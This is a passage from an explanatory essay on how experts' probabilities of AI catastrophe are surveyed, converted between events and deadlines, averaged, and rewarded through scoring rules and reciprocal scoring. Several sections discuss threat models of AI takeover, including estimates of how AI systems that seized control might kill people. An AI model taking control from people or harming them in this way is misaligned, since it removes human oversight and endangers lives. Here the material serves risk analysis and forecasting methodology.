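The format is unlikely to explain most of this difference. The audience had chosen to attend, most of them were presumably not AI researchers, and more than two years of rapid progress in AI separated the two surveys. The report on the event lists all of these as likely reasons for the difference. The event's 50.5% is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how much bands alone change an answer.

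### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many of the questions are written from the perspective of someone already concerned about existential risk (Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Some questions also require respondents to assume that human-level AI will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts.

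Asking about a danger can make it seem more credible. A question about the probability that AI will cause human extinction implies that sensible people consider this possible, and a respondent who has never thought about it may feel that 0% would be arrogant. They may say 5% out of politeness, to take the possibility seriously without endorsing it.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to the well-known extinction figures. Respondents were told to assume human-level AI in the question about extremely bad outcomes, but not in any of the three extinction questions. The question with that assumption also had the lower mean, 9%, so the assumption evidently doesn't explain the high extinction figures.

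Grace replies that the survey covers much more than extinction. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction, even as an example. The survey also includes differently worded questions on several topics, to test whether framing changes the answers. The median answer to each catastrophe question was 5% or 10%.

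This shows that the result doesn't depend on one peculiar sentence. But every version mentions extinction, as any question asking for its probability must, so the answers can't show what researchers would say if nobody had suggested it to them. Dietterich's objection is a fair warning about what the answers mean, but it isn't a reason to prefer any other number.

### Who chose to answer?

Even with a perfectly worded question, a survey could overstate researchers' concern if worried researchers were more likely to answer. With a response rate of 15%, the views of the other 85% of people invited are unknown.

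Grace's main defence is that most people didn't know what they were being asked to discuss, because the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction didn't appear until the third. Almost everyone who started answering finished. Grace also worked out a worst case in which the least worried 5% had dropped out before the end and another 5%, again the least worried, had skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

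AI safety researchers probably responded more often than others, but there are not many of them. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been "a particular interest", and that group must include nearly all the safety researchers. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little".

That is good evidence that enthusiasts did not create the 5% median, but weaker evidence about the effect of sceptics who stayed away. Suppose 55% of respondents gave 5% or more, but only 40% of non-respondents would have. The share among everyone invited would then be 0.15 × 55% + 0.85 × 40%, or about 42%, and the true median would be below 5%. This would require sceptics to have avoided the survey, though the invitation gave them little reason to do so.

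In 2024 the survey's organisers included a link for people to explain why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 of tens of thousands of people used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as campaigns to slow AI progress. Grace takes these responses to suggest that about 10% of non-respondents could have declined for such reasons, though she considers that unlikely.

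Known differences in who responds bias the results in more than one direction. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited, which limits the effect on the overall results. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the average rate and gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower participation would raise the estimate of risk.

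### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey, asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people reply in their own words, without suggesting any dangers. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use of AI (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

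In June and July 2024, the survey went to 99,516 people who had written AI-related papers. They were not paid, and the analysis covers 4,260 of them. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, whereas AI Impacts says it was 4%. The rate depends on who is counted, since 7.6% of those invited started the survey, 5.3% completed it, and 4.3% were included in the analysis. AI Impacts' 15% response rate for its own survey includes everyone who answered any question, so the fairest comparison is probably between the shares who finished, which were 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for University College London.

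The 3.4% is compatible with a median of 5% because the two figures measure different things. The 5% is the probability that the middle respondent gives to an event, while the 3.4% is the share of people who put existential risk ahead of every other worry. If all researchers gave AI catastrophe a 5% chance and were almost certain that AI would flood elections with false stories, they could all name misinformation as their main worry, and the share naming existential risk would be zero. Their main worry could also depend on how much they care about the distant future, or on whether they feel more responsible for harms that are already happening.

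AI Impacts' own results are consistent with this. Grace and her co-authors report that more than half of its 2023 respondents said AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Researchers can think these problems are more pressing than a catastrophe without ruling one out.

The share who had something like AI takeover in mind may also be higher than 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Adding all four to the 3.4% for existential risk gives 12%. This is an upper limit, because one answer could belong to as many as three categories and many answers about alignment or safety were not about catastrophe. The upper limit is close to the share for malicious use, the largest single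 category.

Answers also depended on what people expected from the technology. About half of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Of those who did, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't inevitable. People who doubted this were much more likely to worry about hype.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" whose main dangers come from how people use it. Their survey supports this as a description of researchers' priorities, but it can't show that researchers consider a catastrophe very unlikely, because it had no question about how likely one is. O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and for asking questions that don't allow for other ways of thinking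 about risk. Grace also warns against treating the forecasts as reliable, and describes them as rough estimates.

Answers can also depend on whether researchers choose from a list or use their own words. In the same survey, researchers picked AI's negative effects from a list, and the use of people's data without their consent was among the three they chose most often. When they had to name one worry without a list, only 4.0% of the answers concerned privacy and 1.1% the sourcing of training data.

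## How can numbers about different events be compared and combined?

If one person estimates the chance of an AI takeover and another estimates the chance of extinction, comparing their answers requires a third number, the chance that a takeover leads to extinction. Sometimes one of them has given that number. Otherwise the reader has to guess it, and that guess can affect the comparison more than either original estimate.

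### Putting two estimates on one scale

The conversion takes four steps:

1. Write down each estimate's event, deadline and assumptions, and whether the speaker has adjusted it for other people's views.
2. Look for limits that need no guessing. A narrower event can't be likelier than a broader one that contains it, and an earlier deadline can't make an event likelier.
3. Choose one event and one deadline, and multiply by the conditional probabilities that lead there. Add any other routes to the same event.
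4. Mark each number as stated, borrowed from someone else or guessed, and try a range of values for the guesses.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic both gave estimates in 2026 that look far apart.

| | Shlegeris | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI takeover | AI kills everyone |
| Deadline | Ten years | Ten years |
| Assumptions | None stated | None stated |
| Adjusted for other people's views? | Not stated | Not stated |
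| Estimate | About 35% | More than 10% |

The two estimates differ only in the event they cover, so converting the probability of takeover into a probability of extinction requires the chance that a takeover causes extinction. Ryan Greenblatt puts that chance at 25%, which Shlegeris mostly accepts. Multiplying the 35% probability of takeover by 25% gives about 9%, close to Hubinger's figure.

However, the deadlines don't match. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. He imagines that most deaths would come within a few years, but that the last people might survive much longer. The 9% is therefore the chance of a takeover in the next ten years that eventually kills everyone, whereas Hubinger's deadline applies to the deaths. Under Hubinger's deadline, a takeover in the ninth year would leave only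 one year for extinction to follow.

Neither Shlegeris nor Greenblatt has said how many of these extinctions would be complete within the ten years, so that part of the conversion has to be a guess.

| Part of the calculation | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover within ten years | 35% | Shlegeris |
| Extinction within 300 years, given a takeover | 25% | Greenblatt; Shlegeris mostly agrees |
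| Share of those extinctions complete by the deadline | 20–80% | Guess |
| Extinction without a takeover | Close to 0% | Guess |
| Extinction within ten years | About 2–7% | Result |

Shlegeris says takeover is the main reason he expects huge numbers of deaths in the next decade, which gives some support to the guess that there is almost no chance of extinction without a takeover. The 25% might be too low for a takeover within that decade. Greenblatt thinks less powerful AI systems would be more likely to kill many people, because they would find it harder to take and keep control without doing so.

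Working backwards from Hubinger's 10% avoids having to guess what share of takeovers would cause extinction. If other routes to extinction are ignored, Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover in the next ten years gives a 10% chance of extinction only if at least 29% of those takeovers cause it by the deadline (10 ÷ 35). A reader who doubts that Shlegeris believes this can conclude that Hubinger is more worried about extinction in the next decade, but not by how much, because Hubinger gave only a minimum.

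Sometimes the limits in step 2 are enough to compare two estimates. The median estimate at the 2026 Summit was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. If an AI takeover would be permanent, Shlegeris must give that broader event a probability of at least 35%, so he is more worried than the median attendee.

### From takeover to extinction

Greenblatt's 25% probability of extinction is the sum of his probabilities for three routes. In the most likely one, AI systems expand their industry until the Earth is uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. He thinks systems with all the power and no reason to keep humans alive would eventually kill everyone as a by-product of this expansion.

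But Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources eventually available to the systems. Even a very weak motive might therefore be enough, such as slight concern for people or the expectation of a reward from someone else who cares about them, such as an alien civilisation. He gives about an 85% chance that the systems would have at least a weak motive, and about a 20% chance that a weak one would not be enough, perhaps because rival systems were racing to expand. After allowing for stronger motives and for systems that don't aim to expand quickly, he puts extinction by this route at 15%. He adds about 4% for systems that actively aim to kill people and about 5% for killing during the takeover itself.

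Greenblatt also expects a takeover to kill around half of the people now alive, on average. This includes everyone in the 25% of cases that end in extinction and about 35% of people in the rest (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51). Given Greenblatt's 35% probability of a takeover in the next ten years, a typical person alive today has about an 18% chance of being killed as a result of one. The same beliefs could therefore produce a headline figure of 35%, 18% or 9%, depending on whether the question is about takeover, one person's death or extinction.

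Others who accept the 35% chance of takeover might derive a very different chance of extinction from it. One reader of the notes shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but gave at most a 10–15% chance that AI systems would have even a weak reason to keep people alive. In Greenblatt's framework, at least 85% of takeovers would then cause extinction, which would make the chance of extinction about 30% instead of 9%.

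Probabilities of extinction can also be hard to compare because people may define extinction differently. Greenblatt counts people as dead if AI systems change them drastically against their will, but does not count it as extinction if humanity makes an informed choice to end. Few people who give a probability of extinction say how they treat either case.

### Christiano's numbers and the lists that quote them

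Paul Christiano's views are easier to convert, because his 2023 post gives separate probabilities for takeover (22%), the death of more than half of humans (20%) and a ruined future (46%). The estimates assume that people will do their best to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 33% one day and 66% another. Only his 15% estimate for takeover by systems that humans build was closely related to his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

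Separate numbers can show that people disagree less than they thought. One reader of the post had put the chance of a ruined future at 80–90% and believed that Christiano was closer to 20% than 50%. On seeing the 46%, the reader said their views were closer than they had seemed. Christiano also suggested that someone confident that takeover is a real problem and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities, which would raise the 22% to 44%.

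Separate numbers can also show a disagreement that a single number would not. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said on a podcast that his p(doom) was about 12% and that he gave at least a 9% chance of extinction by 2050. Another reader of Christiano's post pointed out that this makes extinction by 2050 at least three quarters of Buterin's total (9 ÷ 12). Christiano's 20% for mass death is 43% of his 46% p(doom), and some of that 20% would leave survivors. So although Christiano's p(doom) is almost four times Buterin's, Buterin thinks a catastrophe would be much more likely to kill everyone soon than Christiano does. The comparison is rough because their deadlines differ.

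Public lists usually reduce all this to one number per person. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists Christiano at 10–20%, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at 2%, the philosopher Will MacAskill at 3% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 90%. It warns that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was answering only "a somewhat related question" when he gave 50%. The same warning could apply to several of the others.

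*The Economics of p(doom)* gives about 50% for both Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, citing a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. Christiano's 50% presumably comes from his 46% for a ruined future, and Hinton's is his personal estimate before he adjusts for other people's views. The paper says p(doom) typically means human extinction this century, but neither figure was an estimate of that. Christiano's closest estimate to human extinction this century is 20%.

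The same problem affects Toby Ord's estimate, which the paper describes as a one-in-six chance of human extinction by 2100, although Ord was estimating existential catastrophe.

These mismatches matter because the paper goes on to show how such figures could arise from four probabilities:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and p₄ that goals which were good at first later go wrong and can't be corrected. For Hinton's 50%, the paper suggests 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, which give 48%, but stresses that these inputs are illustrative and not Hinton's own. Every route to doom in the formula involves a takeover, but 24 of the 46 percentage points in Christiano's estimate come from outcomes without one, at least as he uses the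 word, so no choice of the four inputs could represent his view properly.

A list of estimates could avoid most of this confusion by including the event and deadline next to each number, and leaving either blank if the speaker didn't specify it.

### Changing the deadline

The simplest way to convert a probability to a different deadline is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is h, the chance of a catastrophe within T years is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. A probability P over T years therefore implies a yearly risk of h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). The Summit's median of 25% by 2100 covers about 74 years, which implies a yearly risk of 0.39% and a ten-year risk of 3.8%.

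Assuming a constant annual risk is reasonable for small changes, such as turning a ten-year estimate into a nine-year one, but it can be badly misleading over longer periods. Shlegeris's 35% over ten years becomes 4.2% a year, which would make a takeover 96% likely by 2100, and nothing he has said suggests he believes that.

The risk may be concentrated in a short period. Christiano put almost all of his takeover probability within ten years of powerful AI, so by his estimate later years would add very little. If Shlegeris's risk halved every decade instead of staying constant, the total would never exceed 58%. The Summit's ten-year figure, by contrast, could be too low. If half of the median attendee's 25% fell in the next ten years, the risk for that decade would be 12.5%, more than three times the 3.8% from the formula.

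*The Economics of p(doom)* allows for this by letting the rate change over time. If m(s) is the rate of extinction at time s, the chance that humanity survives until time t is

M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds).

If the rate m is constant and above zero, extinction is certain eventually, and the average wait is 1/m years, or 100 years if m is 1% a year. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the rate falls fast enough. A constant rate therefore can't match an estimate for all time unless that estimate is 0% or 100%. Respondents to the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues evidently expected the rate to fall, because their mean estimate was 12% for the next 50 years and only 23% for all time.

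Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect, even if the true rate never changes. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or zero. Their ten-year probability is 20%, which the constant-rate formula would convert to 89% over 100 years. But their 100-year probability should be just under 50%, because they think there is a 50% chance that there is no risk at all. Each safe year would also be evidence that the risk is zero.

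When the danger depends on a new technology, it is better to start from the date that technology arrives. Someone who thinks powerful AI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2040, and accepts Christiano's 46% for the ten years afterwards, should put the chance of a ruined future by 2050 at 32% or more (0.7 × 0.46). This is a minimum because AI that arrived in the 2040s could also cause a catastrophe before 2050. Many researchers have published the estimate of AI's arrival that this conversion needs, but hardly any have published a yearly risk of catastrophe.

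### Averaging several people

Averaging estimates only makes sense if they are about the same event. Christiano's 46% and Hubinger's 10% are about different events, so their mean, 28%, isn't the probability of any single event.

If five researchers answer the same question with 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 90%, their mean is 26% and their median is 10%. Many forecasters prefer another average, the geometric mean of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). For five people, the geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of their odds, which is then converted back into a probability. The five odds here are 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111, 0.333 and 9. Their product is 0.000177, its fifth root is 0.178, and the resulting probability is 0.178/1.178, or 15%.

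The table shows how the three averages respond to changes in the answers.

| | Original five | 1% becomes 0.001% | 90% becomes 99.9% | Five more people say 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 26% | 26% | 28% | 14% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15% | 4% | 31% | 4% |

The choice of people can matter more than the choice of average. In the last column, adding five sceptics lowers all three numbers and cuts the median to a tenth of what it was.

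The case for the mean comes from the rules of probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give 1% and 10%. If exactly one is right, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to be, the reader's probability should be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

Combining probabilities with the geometric mean of odds instead of the arithmetic mean can make a good bet look bad. For example, suppose a bet pays $80 if an event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't, and the event's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 9%, at which the bet would lose about $11 on average.

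A critic of the geometric mean imagines two surveyors inspecting a holiday flat. One puts the chance that it collapses tonight at 50%, and the other at one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of their odds is about one in three million, which sounds safe, but nobody should sleep there without a very good reason to trust the second surveyor.

Supporters of the geometric mean reply that each forecaster has some of the evidence, so the estimates usually aren't rival theories of which exactly one is true. On this view, the difference between 1% and 0.001% may reflect real knowledge, which the arithmetic mean almost completely ignores. Using odds also ensures that the combined probabilities of catastrophe and survival add up to 100%. The geometric means of the five probabilities themselves would be 10% for catastrophe and 58% for survival, which add up to only 68%.

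*Aggregating forecasts* discusses a theoretical advantage of the geometric mean of odds called external Bayesianity, which means that forecasters get the same result whether they combine their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 10% and 50%, and both then see evidence that should multiply their odds by four. Their probabilities rise to 31% and 80%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 57% whether they average or update first. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 63% if they average first and 55% if they update first.

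This may not be a defect of the mean, though its critics see it as one. If one forecaster expected the new evidence and the other did not, the first deserves more trust and should get more weight from then on. A method with fixed weights can't make this adjustment.

*Aggregating forecasts* also cites evidence from actual forecasts that favours geometric averaging. That is a good reason to use it for questions like those tested, but the method can only be tested on questions with known answers, which excludes questions about existential catastrophe.

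Some forecasters then move the pooled estimate further from 50%, reasoning that each person has only part of the evidence and so gives a probability too close to 50%. Raising the pooled odds to the power of 1.5, for example, would turn 15% into 7%. This adjustment makes less sense for alignment researchers, who have largely read the same arguments.

The median's main advantage is that one careless or strategic answer can hardly change it. It also best describes a typical respondent. But it doesn't show how worried the most worried respondents are. If the researcher who said 90% had said 11%, the median would still be 10%.

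The choice of average can greatly change the combined estimate. The overall estimates from the twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report have a mean of 17%, a median of just under 3% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.3%, if "over 77%" is counted as 77% and "under 0.001%" as 0.001%. Without the two lowest estimates, the mean rises only to 20%, but the geometric mean of odds rises to more than 7%.

This sensitivity to tiny probabilities is a serious problem here, because changing a survey's format and examples can make people's answers hundreds of thousands of times smaller. The mean is usually the safest choice for deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, provided the high estimates come from people worth listening to. The median and spread are better for describing what a group thinks.

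### The attempt to "dissolve" AI risk

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates, who first posted under the name Froolow, used pooling to argue that the danger was much smaller than most people working on AI risk believed. Bates put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. He wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker whose estimate was 15% if AGI arrived. It was later one of six winners of a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest.

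Bates adapted Carlsmith's six steps to the Future Fund's question and asked readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to give a probability for each step. Forty-two people answered. A program then picked one answer at random for each step, so the six usually came from different people, and multiplied them together. It did this 5,000 times. The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it to explain why humanity has seen no aliens even though typical estimates imply there should be many.

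Just over half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. The results are lopsided because one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the other answers are. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step with a probability of 100% would leave that figure unchanged.

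The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds from the 5,000 runs. The ordinary mean of the results is 9.65%, six times as high, and critics argued that this was the right number to use. If the results describe the different worlds we might live in, the overall probability has to be their mean. According to the essay, 7.6% of the results are above 35%. Those alone contribute at least 2.7 points to the total (0.076 × 35%), so the total can't be 1.6%. Multiplying together the average answers to each step gives almost the same mean, 9.7%, without a simulation.

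Bates accepted the case for the mean but thought that arguing about averages distracted from the spread of the results. Yet the headline figure was 1.6%, and almost all of the respondents had put the overall risk higher than that. All 44 people in Bensinger's survey had also put it higher, with the lowest answer at 1.9%.

Mixing answers from different people also loses information. Suppose one person gives 90% to both steps of a two-step argument, and another gives 10% to both. Multiplying each person's answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If a program instead picks either person's answer at random for each step, the possible totals are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, which average 25%. People who are pessimistic about one step of an argument about AI are often pessimistic about others, so random mixing can understate the danger respondents believe in. Bates acknowledged that the method fails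 when the steps are correlated.

A few low answers also had a large effect. In response to a reader's question, Bates reran the analysis without the most extreme tenth of answers to each step, and the result rose from 1.6% to about 7%. It isn't clear whether Bates removed high answers as well as low ones.

The most basic objection is that the differences between respondents' answers don't show how the risk varies across possible worlds. Two respondents might both say 50%, one because they think our survival is roughly a coin toss, and the other because they think alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% risk, or almost hopeless, with a 99% risk. The survey records the same answer from both, although only the second is describing a safe world and a dangerous one. The answers also don't show whether people could change which world they end up in. For example, if alignment were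 easy for a well-funded company but nearly impossible for everyone else, the risk would depend on who can build AGI, which governments could influence.

Bates was right that an average can hide something a decision-maker needs to know. In an example from the forum discussion, a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, averaged over a 50% risk if a bad electrician wired it and a 1% risk if not. The owner's best move is to find out who did the wiring, since it makes sense to sell or rewire a house with a 50% risk and to do very little about one with a 1% risk. The average risk is still 10%, but the owner should be willing to pay for an inspection.

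For AI, Bates thought the most useful thing to investigate was whether people could contain a system that was trying to disempower them. The 14 respondents who considered themselves experts differed substantially from the others only on this step. These self-described experts gave about a 75% chance that people would fail, while the others gave about 50%.

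## How can forecasters be rewarded when the event can never be scored?

Averaging people's probabilities is only useful if they report what they believe. On ordinary questions, a forecasting tournament can encourage honesty by paying for accuracy. That doesn't work for human extinction, so researchers have looked for other ways to reward honest and careful answers. Most of these methods pay people for predicting one another's answers.

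### Scoring rules and where they fail

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a score. The best-known one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − y)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance scores 0.04 if it doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) uses a version that doubles these numbers but ranks forecasters in the same order.

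The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect the best score when they report their true credence. If a forecaster's credence is q, the score they expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on what they report, so misreporting raises their expected score by (p − q)², which is zero only when p = q. Some equally plausible rules are not proper. If the score were the distance between p and y, without squaring, someone with a credence of 20% would expect a score of 0.32 for saying 20% and a better score, 0.2, for saying 0%.

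The Brier score normally rewards honest forecasts, but it fails for extinction because nobody can collect a reward afterwards. A forecaster who cares only about the payment can therefore ignore the outcome in which everyone dies. If q is the forecaster's actual probability of extinction and p is the reported one, the remaining expected score is (1 − q)p². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when p is zero, so the rule rewards forecasters for calling extinction impossible, however likely they think it is.

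The rule also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.1% and a forecaster reports 1%. This tenfold exaggeration worsens the expected score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. If a tournament deducted $1,000 times the score from each person's prize, the mistake would cost about 8 cents on average, the same as reporting 50.9% when the true probability is 50%.

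It would take a very large number of questions to tell two such forecasters apart, and questions about extinction can't provide even one usable result. Each time a rare event fails to happen, the forecaster who said 0.1% gains 0.000099 on the one who said 1%. When one does happen, the forecaster who said 0.1% loses 0.0179 to the other, which wipes out the gains from about 180 non-events.

The logarithmic score, another proper rule, works better for small probabilities. It penalises forecasters by −ln of the probability they gave to whatever happened. Forecasters who believe 0.1% but report 1% raise their expected penalty by 0.0067, about 40 times the increase from reporting 50.9% when they believe 50%. But this rule still can't reward forecasters unless the outcome is known and they are alive to receive the prize.

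### Bets on the end of the world

Prediction markets have the same problem. A share that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its owner when it pays out, so even someone certain of extinction has no reason to hold it until the end. They might buy it hoping to sell it later to someone more worried, but then its price depends on how traders expect opinion to change.

Prices can also be too high. Suppose a market on extinction by 2100 stands at 3%, and a trader thinks the real chance is close to zero. To bet against extinction, the trader must pay 97 cents for a share that returns $1 in 74 years. A savings account would probably earn that 3% within a year or two, so the trader has little reason to bet. A price of 3% could therefore persist whether everyone in the market believed the chance was 0.1% or 30%.

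A sceptic can bet with someone worried about catastrophe by paying them upfront. The worried person repays the money with interest if the world still exists after an agreed date. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 on these terms. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

The probability that such a loan implies depends on the interest rate the parties assume. If both ignore interest, the bet is fair when the chance of doom is 50%, because Yudkowsky would then expect to repay $100 on average. But if Caplan could have earned 3% a year above inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $147 by 2030, and the bet is fair when the chance of doom is 27% (1 − 147/200). At 5.5% a year, the bet is fair when that chance is about zero, so someone who normally borrows at more than 5.5% above inflation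 should accept the loan even if they have no fear of AI.

The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay after 13 years of expecting the world to end. A careful lender would charge extra for that risk, making the terms even harder to translate into a probability. And a single loan shows at most that the borrower's probability is above some threshold and the lender's is below it.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

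*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that tournaments on such slow, high-stakes questions should also test how well forecasters predict other forecasters' judgements. The main method it recommends is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) set out in *Reciprocal Scoring*. It has four steps:

1. Recruit people with strong forecasting records.
2. Divide them into two groups that can't communicate with each other.
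3. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other group.
4. Pay them more the closer they get, measured by squared distance.

The organisers can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in. Each person expects the other group to be skilled and to be looking for the right answer, so looking for the right answer should also be the best way to predict that group's forecasts.

However, people can also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast how many people will die in pandemics in the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize.

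Bob and Charlie do best by answering carefully if they know that Anna always does the work and if everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number, because they can then match Anna only by working as hard as she does. The assumption that careful work leads to the same number is hard to accept for AI risk, where people who have studied the question for years have reached answers as far apart as 1% and 90%.

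The paper also gives a more general model, in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. If the truth has weight α and the prize has weight π, a forecaster's best answer is

f = (αT + πM) / (α + π),

where T is their own best estimate and M is what they expect other people's average to be. Everyone in the model has unbiased information of their own, and nobody has any other reason to expect the group to differ from them. T and M are then equal, and honesty is the best strategy.

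But suppose an alignment researcher believes 30%, expects the other group to say 2%, and gives four times as much weight to winning the prize as to answering truthfully. The researcher's best answer is then 7.6%. Publishing that number as the researcher's credence would hide most of the disagreement the question was meant to measure.

Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters wouldn't improve their scores by assuming that a group with an excellent record is biased. They add that large teams reduce another problem, which is that someone who has read an obscure article may leave it out of their forecast because the other group won't have seen it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Organisers can discourage laziness by making people explain their forecasts to teammates, and collusion by keeping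 the teams anonymous.

### How well reciprocal scoring worked

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. The participants forecast ten quantities that would be known by the end of the month, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. They were randomly assigned to three groups. The first group competed for $100 prizes based on Brier scores, and the second competed for the same prizes by predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the third group, a lottery decided who won the prizes.

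The table shows each group's median error relative to the lottery group's average. Lower numbers are better. Participants gave five points on a range for each quantity, and the last column counts all five points.

| Group | People | Error of best estimate | Error across whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
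| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat the lottery. Across the whole range, it did worse than ordinary Brier scoring by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes reciprocal scoring's disadvantage against Brier scoring as insignificant, which is right only for the best estimates.

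The review also notes that participants had a stronger incentive to be truthful because they were predicting people more skilled than themselves. A further advantage was that the superforecasters were competing for a prize based on what happened, so anyone trying to predict them was indirectly trying to predict the outcome. This advantage is lost when two groups forecast extinction by predicting each other, because neither group's reward depends on whether extinction happens.

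The second test came closer to this. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with no sudden change of policy, and how many would die under each of 13 policies, such as a federal mask mandate. Nobody could observe most of these outcomes, because the country would not adopt all 13 policies separately. The teams did not communicate with each other, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

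The teams agreed with one another but forecast too few deaths. Their combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and just under 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. The teams had access to the same epidemiological models and news stories, which may explain both their agreement and their shared optimism. Later research supported some of their rankings, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they had considered the most effective single policy.

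In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and put the average difference at only 15%. But they were forecasting a disease with daily statistics. People predicting the answers of a group that they think is badly wrong about AI would have much more reason to depart from their own view. The organisers of a 2022 tournament on existential risks nevertheless used reciprocal scoring, because its longest-range questions could not be scored in the ordinary way.

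### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a different method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. People give their own answer to a multiple-choice question and predict what share of respondents will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

The score of a person who chooses answer k is

ln(xₖ / yₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ).

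Here xⱼ is the share of people who choose answer j, yⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and pⱼ is this person's prediction of it. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions and reaches its maximum, zero, when the person predicts every share exactly.

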